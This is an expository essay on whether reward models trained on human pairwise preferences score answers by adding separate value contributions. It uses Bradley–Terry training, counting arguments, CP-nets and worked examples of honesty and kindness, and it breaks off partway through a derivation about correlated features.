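# Do learned reward models represent human values in factored, compositional form?

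## What it means for a reward model to hold values as separate parts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and a possible answer and returns a single number, a score for how good people would find that answer. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody has written a workable formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices, fit a model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgement on answers that no person has read.

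Many of the answers a reward model scores combine features in ways that never came up in training. Suppose the training data contained blunt honest answers and friendly dishonest ones, and the model now has to score a friendly honest one. It might add separate contributions for honesty and friendliness, or it might score the answer by its resemblance to whole answers from the training data. If the contributions are separate, a correction to the weight of honesty in one kind of answer carries over to every other kind, whereas a model that compares whole answers applies the correction to other answers only to the extent that they resemble the corrected ones.

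### How people's choices become a score

The method in its present form goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the method to written answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the project's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each pair in a ranking became a comparison.

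Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), they replace the component that outputs words with a linear projection, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal layer.

To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons:

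$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. The log-odds that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ equal $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$.

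Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\phi$, to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i$ is the prompt in comparison $i$, $y_i^+$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_i^-$ the one that the person rejected. A pair in which the chosen answer leads by 2 points adds about 0.13 to the sum before averaging. If it trails by 2 points, the pair adds about 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

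The formula uses only the differences between scores. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's choices reflect a single score for each answer, regardless of what it is compared with. If people prefer answer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the model requires them to prefer A to C at 9 to 1. Real choices may not fit this pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out exactly when comparison data fit the model, and showed that otherwise training settles on the closest set of choice probabilities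 that does fit. The model doesn't restrict how the scores are produced, so scores built from separate judgements can satisfy it as well as scores copied from a list.

Developers use the finished model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the chatbot's starting behaviour. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a recipe in which an openly available reward model supplied all the rewards at this stage, and the developers added a separate penalty proportional to the answer's length. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without changing the chatbot. *C2* (2026) presents a reward model that works with written rubrics. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from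 43.9% when this model chose among four answers to 47.5% when it chose among sixteen.

Either way, the reward model has to score answers based on very little information. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and picks the more cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records which answer won, but not how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers.

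### Sixteen answers to one question

An amateur writer might give an AI model a short story and ask whether it is ready to send to a publisher. The answer can be honest or dishonest, kind or harsh, formal or informal, and long or short, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. For example, a kind, dishonest, informal, short answer would be brief flattery, while a harsh, dishonest, formal, long one would be a detailed attack on a good story.

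Honesty and kindness are value-laden features here, meaning that people judge an answer to be better or worse because of them. Formality and length are neutral features, meaning that they should not affect the judgement for this writer. Whether a feature is value-laden or neutral depends on the request. Formality matters in a letter to a court, and length matters when someone asks for a one-sentence summary or for complete instructions on taking a medicine.

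Length is hard to classify as neutral in practice. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers independent of their quality. It collects pairs in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, which a reward model that relies on length would get wrong. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that reducing length everywhere can remove informative content, since longer answers sometimes win because they contain more. People's own impressions don't fully separate length from quality either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what participants perceived in the answers they chose with measurable properties of the text, and finds that length was the strongest correlate of perceived factuality, though the link was modest (a coefficient of 0.16). Researchers therefore have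 to judge whether length is neutral for a particular prompt before they can call any use of it a mistake.

### Four ways to score the sixteen

The variables $h$, $k$, $f$ and $l$ stand for honest, kind, formal and long. Each equals 1 if the answer has that feature and 0 if not. The weights below are for one fixed prompt and may be quite different for another.

| Way of scoring | Formula | Adjustable numbers | An answer type missing from training |
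|---|---|---|---|
| Table | one entry for each of the 16 cases | 15 (16, less one because only gaps count) | its entry is arbitrary |
| Additive score | $w_h h + w_k k + w_f f + w_l l$ | 4 | sum of known contributions |
| Pairwise interactions | additive score plus terms such as $w_{hk}\,hk$ | 10 | sum of known contributions, if training fixed the terms for its pairs |
| Similarity to stored cases | $\sum_i a_i K(c, c_i)$ | one per stored case | depends on the measure of similarity |

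The table can express any judgement, including any of the roughly 21 trillion possible rankings of 16 answers, and for the same reason it offers no guidance about a case with no data. In an additive score, honesty always contributes the same amount. Suppose honesty is worth 3 points, kindness 1 and the neutral features nothing. An honest harsh answer then scores 3 and a dishonest kind one scores 1, so people should prefer the honest one about 88% of the time, whether the answers are formal or informal, long or short. Four well-chosen comparisons are enough to determine the weights if people's choices are consistent enough, but not if two features always occur together in training.

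Two features interact when the contribution of one depends on the other. Many people would say that kindness improves an honest answer to the writer and makes a dishonest one worse, since kind dishonesty is flattery. In the formula $3h - k + 2hk$, kindness adds 1 point to an honest answer and takes 1 point from a dishonest one. Four features form six pairs, so including every pairwise interaction adds six numbers. Adding terms for the four triples and for all four features together brings the total to 15, and the formula then only restates the table.

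In the formula for similarity scoring, $c$ is the new answer's combination of features, $c_i$ is a case from training, $K$ measures how alike they are, and $a_i$ is a weight that training attaches to the stored case. Statisticians call this a kernel model. Whether it adds up parts depends entirely on $K$. If $K$ is the number of shared features, the sum rearranges into one contribution per feature, so the score is additive. If $K$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the result is the table.

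Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed the range between learning separate parts and memorising whole cases, for models in which similarity depends only on how many features two cases share. On a new combination, such a model can only add up values for the single features and for the sub-combinations that occurred in training. They also showed that in networks with random weights and a standard activation function, the similarity measure moves towards exact matching as the network gets deeper, until in the limit the network works as a look-up table. The difference between parts and whole cases is therefore one of degree, at least in this family of models.

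### Three claims that come apart

When someone says that a reward model "has learned honesty as a separate value", they could mean any of three things.

- **The score is additive.** Honesty contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. This concerns the scores alone and could be true of a network whose internals nobody has looked at.
- **The representation is factored.** Inside the network, each feature can vary without disturbing the encoding of the others.
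- **The model generalises compositionally.** It gives correct scores, by people's standards, to combinations that were absent from training but whose parts were all present.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) define a factored representation precisely. They compare it with a joint encoding, which tracks every combination of hidden factors, so the number of dimensions it needs multiplies with each new factor. A factored representation gives each factor its own directions, at right angles to the rest, so the dimensions add instead. By their formula, four two-valued features would take 15 dimensions jointly and 4 in factored form. They also trained small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) on artificial sequences with five independent factors. The transformers used about 10 dimensions, where a joint encoding would have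 needed 135 to capture the same share of the variation. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find separate parts in a language model. Reward models are usually built from language models, but the result doesn't cover the scores they produce.

In fact any two of the three claims can hold while the remaining one fails. Three made-up networks are enough to show it.

Suppose people judge the writer's sixteen answers by $3h + k$, and a network's scores match theirs on all sixteen, including any that were missing from training. Inside the network, one group of neurons detects honesty in formal prose and another detects it in casual prose, and each group adds 3 points. The score is additive, but the representation isn't factored, because switching from formal to casual prose moves honesty to another place in the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune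 and colleagues, 2025) reports real pairs of networks along these lines, though in a toy domain. In one pair, two small networks drew the same picture of a skull. The one from an open-ended evolutionary search was divided fairly cleanly into parts, while the one from conventional training had the same concepts split up and tangled with each other.

A theorem seems to point the other way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that success on new combinations does force a factored encoding, given some conditions. A linear readout has to recover the value of every feature, it has to work on all combinations whichever of the permitted training sets it came from, and its probabilities must stay the same from one such set to another. These are strong conditions, and a reward model has no need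 to meet them. It outputs one score, and nothing in its training loss requires that anyone could read honesty back out of its last layer. (In the image models that Uselis and colleagues measured, the factorisation was only partial anyway.)

For the same people, a network could encode all four features perfectly separately but add them up with the wrong weights, such as 1 for honesty, 1 for kindness and 3 for length. It could easily learn such weights from data in which longer answers usually win. A long, harsh, dishonest answer would then score 3 and a short, kind, honest one would score 2. The network would recommend the wrong answer even though its representation is factored and its score is additive.

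Besides having bad weights, a factored network can fail by mixing its factors in later layers. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, gave a network the horizontal and vertical position of a spot as separate inputs and trained it to draw the spot. Every horizontal and every vertical position occurred in training, but combinations from the middle of the image did not. When given a position there, the network drew several spots at once, overlaying images from its training data, because its later layers had mixed the two inputs. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) reports two earlier studies of image models in which separation of features was either unrelated to success on new combinations or associated with less of it.

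In the last case, the people now dislike flattery and judge by $3h - k + 2hk$. A network encodes honesty and kindness separately in its middle layers, multiplies them in later layers, and reproduces the human scores on every combination. Its middle layers are factored and its scores are correct, but the scores are not additive. An additive score would be wrong because kindness adds 1 when honesty is present and subtracts 1 when it is absent, and a single weight can't do both. In the standard architecture, the final step is a weighted sum, so the score would be additive if the last layer held only one separate vector per feature. A network that scores flattery correctly therefore has to compute "honest and kind" as an additional feature before the final step.

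### Which evidence bears on which claim

Additivity is the easiest to test, because a reward model will score any answer it receives. Testing one pair of features, such as honesty and kindness, takes four answers. The test compares how much kindness adds to the score of an honest answer with how much it adds to the score of a dishonest one. A ranking is not enough, because it doesn't show the sizes of these differences. Scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4 for dishonest-harsh, dishonest-kind, honest-harsh and honest-kind answers are additive, while scores of 0, 1, 3 and 6 are not, though both sets rank the answers in the same order. The equivalent test with human judges needs choice frequencies, from which one can compute log-odds.

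The two skull networks show that scores alone cannot establish a factored representation. Establishing one requires measuring the network's internal activity, and preferably changing how one feature is encoded and checking whether the others stay the same. Finding that a reward model encodes honesty does not show how much honesty affects the score.

The test for compositional generalisation is to leave certain combinations of values out of training, then compare the reward model's scores on those combinations with human judgements. High accuracy on ordinary test pairs is weaker evidence, since those pairs may contain the same combinations as the training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found that good accuracy on its own comparisons was necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF.

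## The counting argument against stored preference rankings

The table for the amateur writer's question had sixteen entries, and a patient person could fill it in. But an answer may or may not also quote from the story, suggest a publisher, open with a greeting, or use bullet points. Adding those four features expands the table to 256 entries.

If options differ in $n$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^n$ of them, and a preference ranking has to place every one. Each added feature doubles the list, even a neutral one such as bullet points, because every answer can now appear with or without it. Once $n$ is moderately large, no person could have considered the options one by one, and no model could hold the list in memory. Yet people readily compare options they have never seen, so they must be using something much shorter than the ranking.

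Research on preferences over combinatorial domains, where options are built by combining features, often begins from this argument. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, say that assessing preferences outcome by outcome is usually infeasible because the number of outcomes is exponential. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, apply the point both to asking people for the ranking and to storing it. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary elections, where voters can rank a handful of candidates. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, contrast this with California's ballot on the day of the 2012 presidential election, which included eleven referenda. Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible joint outcomes.

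### Thirty features

Thirty binary features give $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, options. An additive score covers all of them with 30 weights. Adding an interaction term for each of the 435 pairs of features brings the total to 465 numbers.

Ranking all the options by comparing two at a time would take at least 31 billion comparisons in the worst case, however cleverly someone chose the pairs, because each answer might eliminate at most half of the remaining rankings. At one comparison per second, without sleep, that would take about 970 years, so no person has built a full ranking this way.

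A phone could store a full ranking of the options that thirty features produce, since specifying one ranking of 1.07 billion options takes about 31 billion bits, or 3.8 gigabytes. A reward model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits. The ranking exceeds that capacity at 32 features, and at 40 features it takes about 42 trillion bits. Written answers surely differ in more than 40 ways, so such a model could not store a full ranking of them either. But even with thirty features, developers would run out of data long before the model ran out of memory, because they would need evidence about nearly every one of the billion entries.

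Much of the list is repetition. Suppose that only five of the thirty features are value-laden. Then people would judge only 32 kinds of answer differently, and each kind appears in $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, versions. A model that ignored the 25 neutral features would need a table of only 32 entries, so it could avoid storing the billion-entry list without adding anything up.

### How few rankings an additive score can produce

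An additive score is short because the additive form excludes most conceivable rankings. Ignoring ties, a ranking is additive if at least one additive score would produce it.

If answers differ only in whether they are honest and whether they are kind, there are four kinds of answer and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. An additive score gives each feature a positive or negative weight, so there are four combinations of signs. The signs determine which answer ranks first (both features as people want them) and which ranks last (neither). The other two answers each have one feature as people want it, so their order depends on which weight is larger in size. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 additive rankings out of 24.

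The judgement from the previous section that dislikes flattery, $3h - k + 2hk$, gives one of the other 16.

Three features give eight kinds of answer, which can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways. *Building Voters* (Calaway, 2016) describes symmetries that simplify counting the additive rankings. Swapping yes and no for a feature, or swapping the names of two features, turns one additive ranking into another. There are $2^3 \times 3! = 48$ such relabellings, so we can count the additive rankings with positive weights $w_1 < w_2 < w_3$ and multiply by 48. With these weights, the answer with no features is worst, followed by the one with only feature 1 and then the one with only feature 2. The answer with all three features is best, followed by the one with features 2 and 3 and then the one with features 1 and 3. The remaining two answers, one with only feature 3 and the other with features 1 and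 2, can go in either order. There are therefore 2 × 48 = 96 additive rankings, or one in 420 of all possible rankings.

Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* gives a geometric way to count additive rankings. If the weights are the coordinates of a point, the points where two options tie form a flat boundary through the origin, and all points between the same boundaries produce the same ranking. With two features, four boundary lines cut the plane into eight sectors. With four features, 40 boundaries divide the space into at most 19,840 regions, so fewer than one in a billion of the 21 trillion possible rankings of sixteen options are additive.

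Perfect consistency about each feature isn't enough for additivity either. Suppose a person's preferences about any group of features never depend on the features outside the group. Social choice theorists call such preferences completely separable, and *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019) identifies them with orderings that probability theorists study under another name. Weights can always represent such preferences when there are at most four features, but not always when there are five. In Maclagan's example, a person prefers features 1 and 2 to feature 4, features 1 and 4 to features 2 and 3, features 2 and 4 to features 1 and 5, and features 3 and 5 to features 1, 2 and 4. Adding the four corresponding inequalities would make $2w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3 + 2w_4 + w_5$ greater than itself, so no weights can represent these preferences.

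In rankings at the other extreme, no group of features can be judged without knowing the rest. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) cites a proof by Hodge and TerHaar that, as the number of features grows, a random ranking is almost certain to be of this kind.

These counts show how much someone assumes by choosing an additive score, but they aren't evidence about people, who don't draw their preferences at random. If the additive assumption is wrong, separate judgements can add up to something that nobody wants. In Calaway's example, a town votes on a women's soccer team, a men's soccer team and a stadium. Each team loses by 49% to 51%, while the stadium wins with 54%. The town gets a stadium with no team, although everyone who voted for the stadium also voted for at least one team.

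### Shorter descriptions that allow exceptions

One way to keep a description short without insisting that each feature always counts the same is to start from statements that people find natural to make. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, use the example of preferring programming tutors who got an A in software engineering, other things being equal (*ceteris paribus*). This statement determines which of two tutors is preferred if they differ only in that grade, but not if they also differ in whether they can work on Tuesdays. With thirty features, it still settles the order of 537 million pairs of options.

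A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, organises such statements. According to Boutilier and colleagues, building one takes two steps. For each feature, the person names the other features that could change their preference about it, which are its parents. Then the person states a preference for every combination of the parents' values, other things being equal. For the writer's question the net might look like this:

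| Feature | Parents | Preference, other things being equal |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | none | honest over dishonest |
| Kindness | honesty | if honest, kind over harsh; if dishonest, harsh over kind |

The second row puts honest and harsh below honest and kind, and dishonest and kind below dishonest and harsh. The first row puts dishonest and harsh below honest and harsh. These comparisons form a chain, so three statements rank all four answers in the same order as $3h - k + 2hk$.

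With thirty features and at most two parents each, the tables have at most 120 rows in total. But if one feature depended on all 29 others, its table alone would have 537 million rows, so the method is compact only if most features have few parents. Bigot and colleagues also note that most rankings cannot be represented by a CP-net without circular dependencies.

CP-nets also leave out how much each feature matters. Suppose kindness were always better, whether or not the answer was honest. The statements would then put the honest kind answer first and the dishonest harsh one last, but they wouldn't rank the honest harsh answer against the dishonest kind one. Boutilier and colleagues note that preferences of this sort don't imply any particular trade-off. An additive score with weights of 3 and 1 does imply one. A reward model must also specify the size of each gap between scores, because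 the Bradley–Terry model turns that size into a probability.

McGeachie and Doyle give algorithms for turning such statements into a utility function, which gives better options higher numbers. One algorithm scores an option by counting the steps in the longest chain of successively worse options below it. It gives the four answers in the net above scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. These scores have the right order, but the algorithm makes the gaps equal regardless of how the person feels about flattery.

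The same paper gives an example in which a few statements rank many options. Write each option as four digits, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The first rule prefers a final 1 to a final 0, the second prefers an ending of 10 to 01, the third prefers 100 to 011, and the last prefers 1000 to 0111. Each rule compares options whose earlier digits, if any, are equal. Together the four rules rank all sixteen options in the order of the binary numbers from 15 down to 0. Getting from 1111 to 0000 by applying one rule at a time takes 15 steps, and with thirty features it would take over a billion. A short description can therefore be slow to use, though in this case additive weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give the same order directly.

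Bigot and colleagues use generalised additive independence (GAI), which scores an option by adding numerical terms that may each depend on a small group of features instead of just one. Their example is a menu with beef or fish, red or white wine, and lemon or mustard. A diner prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon. Separate weights for the three features can't produce both preferences. Adding values from two tables, one for main course and wine and the other for main course and condiment, reproduces the diner's whole ranking of the eight meals.

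How much this saves depends on the size of the largest group. For thirty yes-or-no features, leaving out a constant that doesn't affect comparisons, the score needs the following:

| Largest group of features allowed to interact | Independent numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 (additive score) | 30 |
| 2 | 465 |
| 3 | 4,525 |
| 30 (full table) | 1,073,741,823 |

So allowing exceptions doesn't require the billion-entry list, as long as each exception involves only a few features. The rule about flattery needs just one pair of features. Someone who accepts the counting argument can also accept that kindness and honesty interact, that length matters more in formal answers, and that there are a few hundred similar interactions.

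Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, shows that even fewer judgements can be enough. In his scheme, a person has a prioritised list of yes-or-no criteria, and the first one that separates two options determines which is preferred. Sorting options into $n$ ranks this way takes only $\log_2 n$ criteria, rounded up. A person with 1.07 billion ranks needs 30 criteria, compared with about 576 quadrillion pairwise preferences. Mandler treats the criteria as the basic description of the person and derives the ranking from them.

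Two criteria are enough to rank the answers to the writer: whether the answer is honest, and whether its tone fits, meaning that it is kind if honest and harsh if dishonest. Together they give the ranking that puts flattery last. The second criterion is allowed because a criterion can be any division of the options into two classes, however complicated. With that freedom, 30 criteria can produce any ranking of a billion options, because the criteria can be the binary digits of each option's position in the ranking. But writing down an arbitrary division of a billion options takes a billion bits, so 30 such criteria take about as much space as the ranking itself. Mandler's scheme saves space only when each criterion is simple to state or easy to recognise.

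In the example with tone, let $t$ be 1 if the tone fits and 0 if it doesn't. The formula $3h - k + 2hk$ then equals $4h + t - 1$ for all four answers, so the same scores that contain an interaction between honesty and kindness are additive in honesty and fitting tone. Any ranking is additive if we can invent the features, so calling a reward model additive means little unless we fix the features first. Honesty and kindness are reasonable choices because people name them when they explain their judgements, but a network trained on those judgements could just as well use fitting tone.

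### Values that follow from other values

The descriptions so far take the person's preferences as given and aim to record them compactly. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) addresses how a person arrives at them. In its model, a person attends at any time to certain properties of the options, called motivationally salient properties. A separate ordering, the weighing relation, ranks combinations of properties. To compare two options, the person takes the salient properties of each and looks up which combination ranks higher.

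They illustrate this with four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not sweet and healthy or not healthy. The weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. A person who attends to both properties ranks the cakes in that order. A person who attends only to sweetness likes the two sweet cakes equally and prefers them to the others, and a person who attends only to healthiness does the same with the two healthy cakes. A person who attends to neither property is indifferent among all four. The same weighing relation thus yields four different preference rankings, and a person's preferences can change without a change in the weighing relation.

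This explains how a person can deal with neutral features. One of Dietrich and List's axioms is that a person is indifferent between two options with the same salient properties, so formality has no effect when it isn't salient. The other is that attending to an additional property doesn't change a comparison if neither option has it. But Dietrich and List state in a footnote that their definition doesn't require properties to be separable. The weighing relation may rank combinations in any order, so with 30 salient properties it would again have a billion entries. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the account to multi-attribute utility theory, a standard approach in decision analysis that also applies preferences to lists of attributes. Both reduce options to the properties that matter, and both need a further assumption to keep the number of combinations manageable.

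De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks for that assumption in how people reason. He starts from what he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than they ever show in their behaviour. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run away from one. An AI system that learns values from behaviour has to predict the rest from a limited sample, including attitudes to technologies that have never existed and disasters that have never happened.

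His solution is that people value most things for their effects on other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would also rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because he knows that people value their health and believe scorpions are dangerous. In the same way, someone who knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and that she believes flu vaccines are effective can infer that she values being vaccinated.

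De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake and the $x_i$ are other outcomes that it affects. In a simplified version, the impact on one such outcome $x$ is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = {} & \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] \\ & - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

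The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. The first bracket is the expected value if $o$ happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't.

He gives no figures for Miriam, but made-up ones show how the formula works. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The expected value is −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so the impact is 6. If she also dislikes the injection by 1 point, being vaccinated is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to her.

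Now suppose she believes she is already immune. Her risk is 0% either way, so the impact is 0 and being vaccinated is worth −1. The impact and the value are also 0 and −1 if she believes the vaccine doesn't work. Her basic values are the same in all three cases, but the vaccine is worth having only in the first.

Miriam's values are not additive in the features an observer would list, such as "vaccinated" and "already immune". Vaccination adds 5 points if she isn't immune and subtracts 1 if she is. The formula sums over the more basic outcomes that vaccination affects, and her beliefs determine how much each one contributes. Her values are still generative, meaning that a few basic ones produce judgements about outcomes she has never considered.

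A reward model could score unfamiliar answers well in the same way, by working out what following their advice would lead to. It would then need an accurate picture of the world as well as a list of values. On de Font-Reaulx's account, people still need a lot of information to form preferences, but much of it is in beliefs they have for other purposes anyway. He leaves open how many things people value for their own sake. He also raises a difficulty about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because they think it harmless, it isn't clear whether an AI system should go by what they want or by what they would want if they knew better.

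People may not reason their way to all of their values, however. More speculatively, values may be concepts that people learn mainly from language and culture. Approval would then spread between concepts that people often encounter together, even if one gives no reason to value the other. This could explain why a person's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate. A set of such concepts would also be far shorter than a ranking, and people could use it to judge new cases, but their judgments would depend on which familiar ideas a case resembles.

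### How much the counting argument establishes

Many economists would reply that they never believed in a stored ranking. As de Font-Reaulx himself explains, a utility function in economics is only a way of representing a preference ranking with numbers. Someone has a utility function if their choices are consistent enough for such numbers to exist. The person chooses as if consulting a list, just as a ball falls as if solving an equation. On this reading, the number of options is no problem, because the list is part of the economist's description and doesn't have to be stored in anyone's head.

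The reply is good, and it leaves the counting argument with few opponents where people are concerned. The argument still limits what can be going on inside a person who chooses in this way, but an economist who only wants to describe choices can leave that question to psychologists. The question is harder to set aside for a reward model, because a particular network computes the score, and developers care how it does so because they will use it on answers that no person has checked. The argument does rule out a stored list of every possible answer, but nobody was proposing that design, since a reward model has a fixed number of parameters and computes each score when it needs it.

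This doesn't mean that the parameters must encode separate values, because a very short description can still be as far from additive as possible. Suppose a rule scores an answer 1 if it has an even number of the thirty features and 0 otherwise. The rule fits in one sentence and covers all 1.07 billion options, but changing any single feature flips the score, and the direction of the change depends on all 29 others. Nobody judges answers this way, so the example shows only that such descriptions are possible.

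The similarity scoring described in the previous section is a more realistic alternative. With 100,000 comparisons of two answers each, the model would store at most 200,000 cases, but it could score all of the billion options by comparing them with those cases. Depending on how it measures resemblance, it may do this without a separate weight for honesty.

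## What training comparisons can and cannot teach about new combinations

Section 1 began with a reward model that has seen blunt honest answers and friendly dishonest ones, and now has to score a friendly honest one. Let $v$ be 1 if an answer is honest and $s$ be 1 if its style is friendly, and take the blunt dishonest answer as the baseline. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect comparisons, every way of scoring the four kinds of answer has the form

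$$r(v,s) = a\,v + b\,s + c\,v s$$

Suppose people prefer the blunt honest answer to the baseline 88% of the time, and the friendly dishonest answer 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $a = \ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ and $b = \ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. An additive model sets $c = 0$, so it scores the friendly honest answer at $a + b \approx 3$ and predicts that it will beat the baseline 95% of the time.

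But people might like a friendly tone in general and find it patronising in an honest rejection. If $c = -2$, the friendly honest answer scores 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 point and beats the baseline only 73% of the time. The additive model also wrongly ranks the friendly honest answer above the blunt honest one, while 73% of people would choose the blunt one.

Adding more comparisons among the three familiar kinds of answer, however many, wouldn't help estimate the interaction, because $vs$ is 0 for all of them. Those answers determine the score of a friendly honest answer only if there is no interaction or its size is already known. A modest number of comparisons that include a friendly honest answer would be enough to estimate the interaction.

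Developers would need data on every combination of features to avoid making any assumption about interactions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state this condition in terms of causal inference. They model a pair of answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome, and they summarise each text by the features that affect its score. Their condition, latent positivity, is that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing in the comparisons. If it holds and nothing about the raters confounds the data, the average choice between texts with given features predicts the choice between new texts with the same features. Thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations, so no dataset comes close to covering them all. Every reward model therefore relies on some assumption about interactions, whether or not its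 developers have stated one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also argue that features of the prompt rarely have a purely additive effect. Such an effect would cancel in every comparison, because both answers share the prompt. In their example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A reward model that has learned about conciseness only from summaries will misjudge stories, however many summaries it has seen.

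### Features that always occur together

Now suppose every training comparison sets a friendly honest answer against a blunt dishonest one, and people choose the friendly honest answer 95% of the time. Even if we know the score is additive, we can infer only that $a + b = 3$. The choice between a blunt honest answer and a friendly dishonest one depends on $a - b$, which could be anything.

| Honesty ($a$) | Friendliness ($b$) | Friendly honest over blunt dishonest | Blunt honest over friendly dishonest |
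|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

All four rows fit the training data equally well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that nobody can separate the effects of perfectly correlated features, and that strong correlations make large amounts of data necessary. In their example, work-related questions tend to get formal answers, so the data may lack informal answers to them.

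A few exceptions help, but how much they help depends on how many there are. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons compare a blunt, honest answer with a friendly, dishonest one, only those 100 provide information about $a - b$, and the other 9,900 don't help tell honesty from friendliness. If the true difference is 1 point, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.23, compared with 0.05 for $a + b$.

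The problem also affects methods that start from an explicit list of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate an agent's priorities, represented as weights on separate values, from its behaviour. In one test case, a simulation of route choice on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads, correlations among the values make the weights harder to learn.

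Training still has to end with particular numbers, so something other than the data picks a row of the table. For a linear model we can work out which one. Suppose the network encodes honesty along one direction with strength $\alpha_v$ and friendliness along another, at right angles, with strength $\alpha_s$. Training adjusts only the final weights $w_v$ and $w_s$, starting from zero. Each comparison pushes the weights along the difference between the two encodings, which is always $(\alpha_v, \alpha_s)$, so the weights remain proportional to it:

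$$w_v = k\,\alpha_v, \qquad w_s = k\,\alpha_s$$

Of all the weights that fit the data, these have the smallest sum of squares, which is why the result is called the smallest-norm solution. Honesty contributes $w_v\alpha_v = k\alpha_v^2$ to the score and friendliness contributes $k\alpha_s^2$. The share that goes to friendliness is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha_s^2}{\alpha_v^2 + \alpha_s^2}$$

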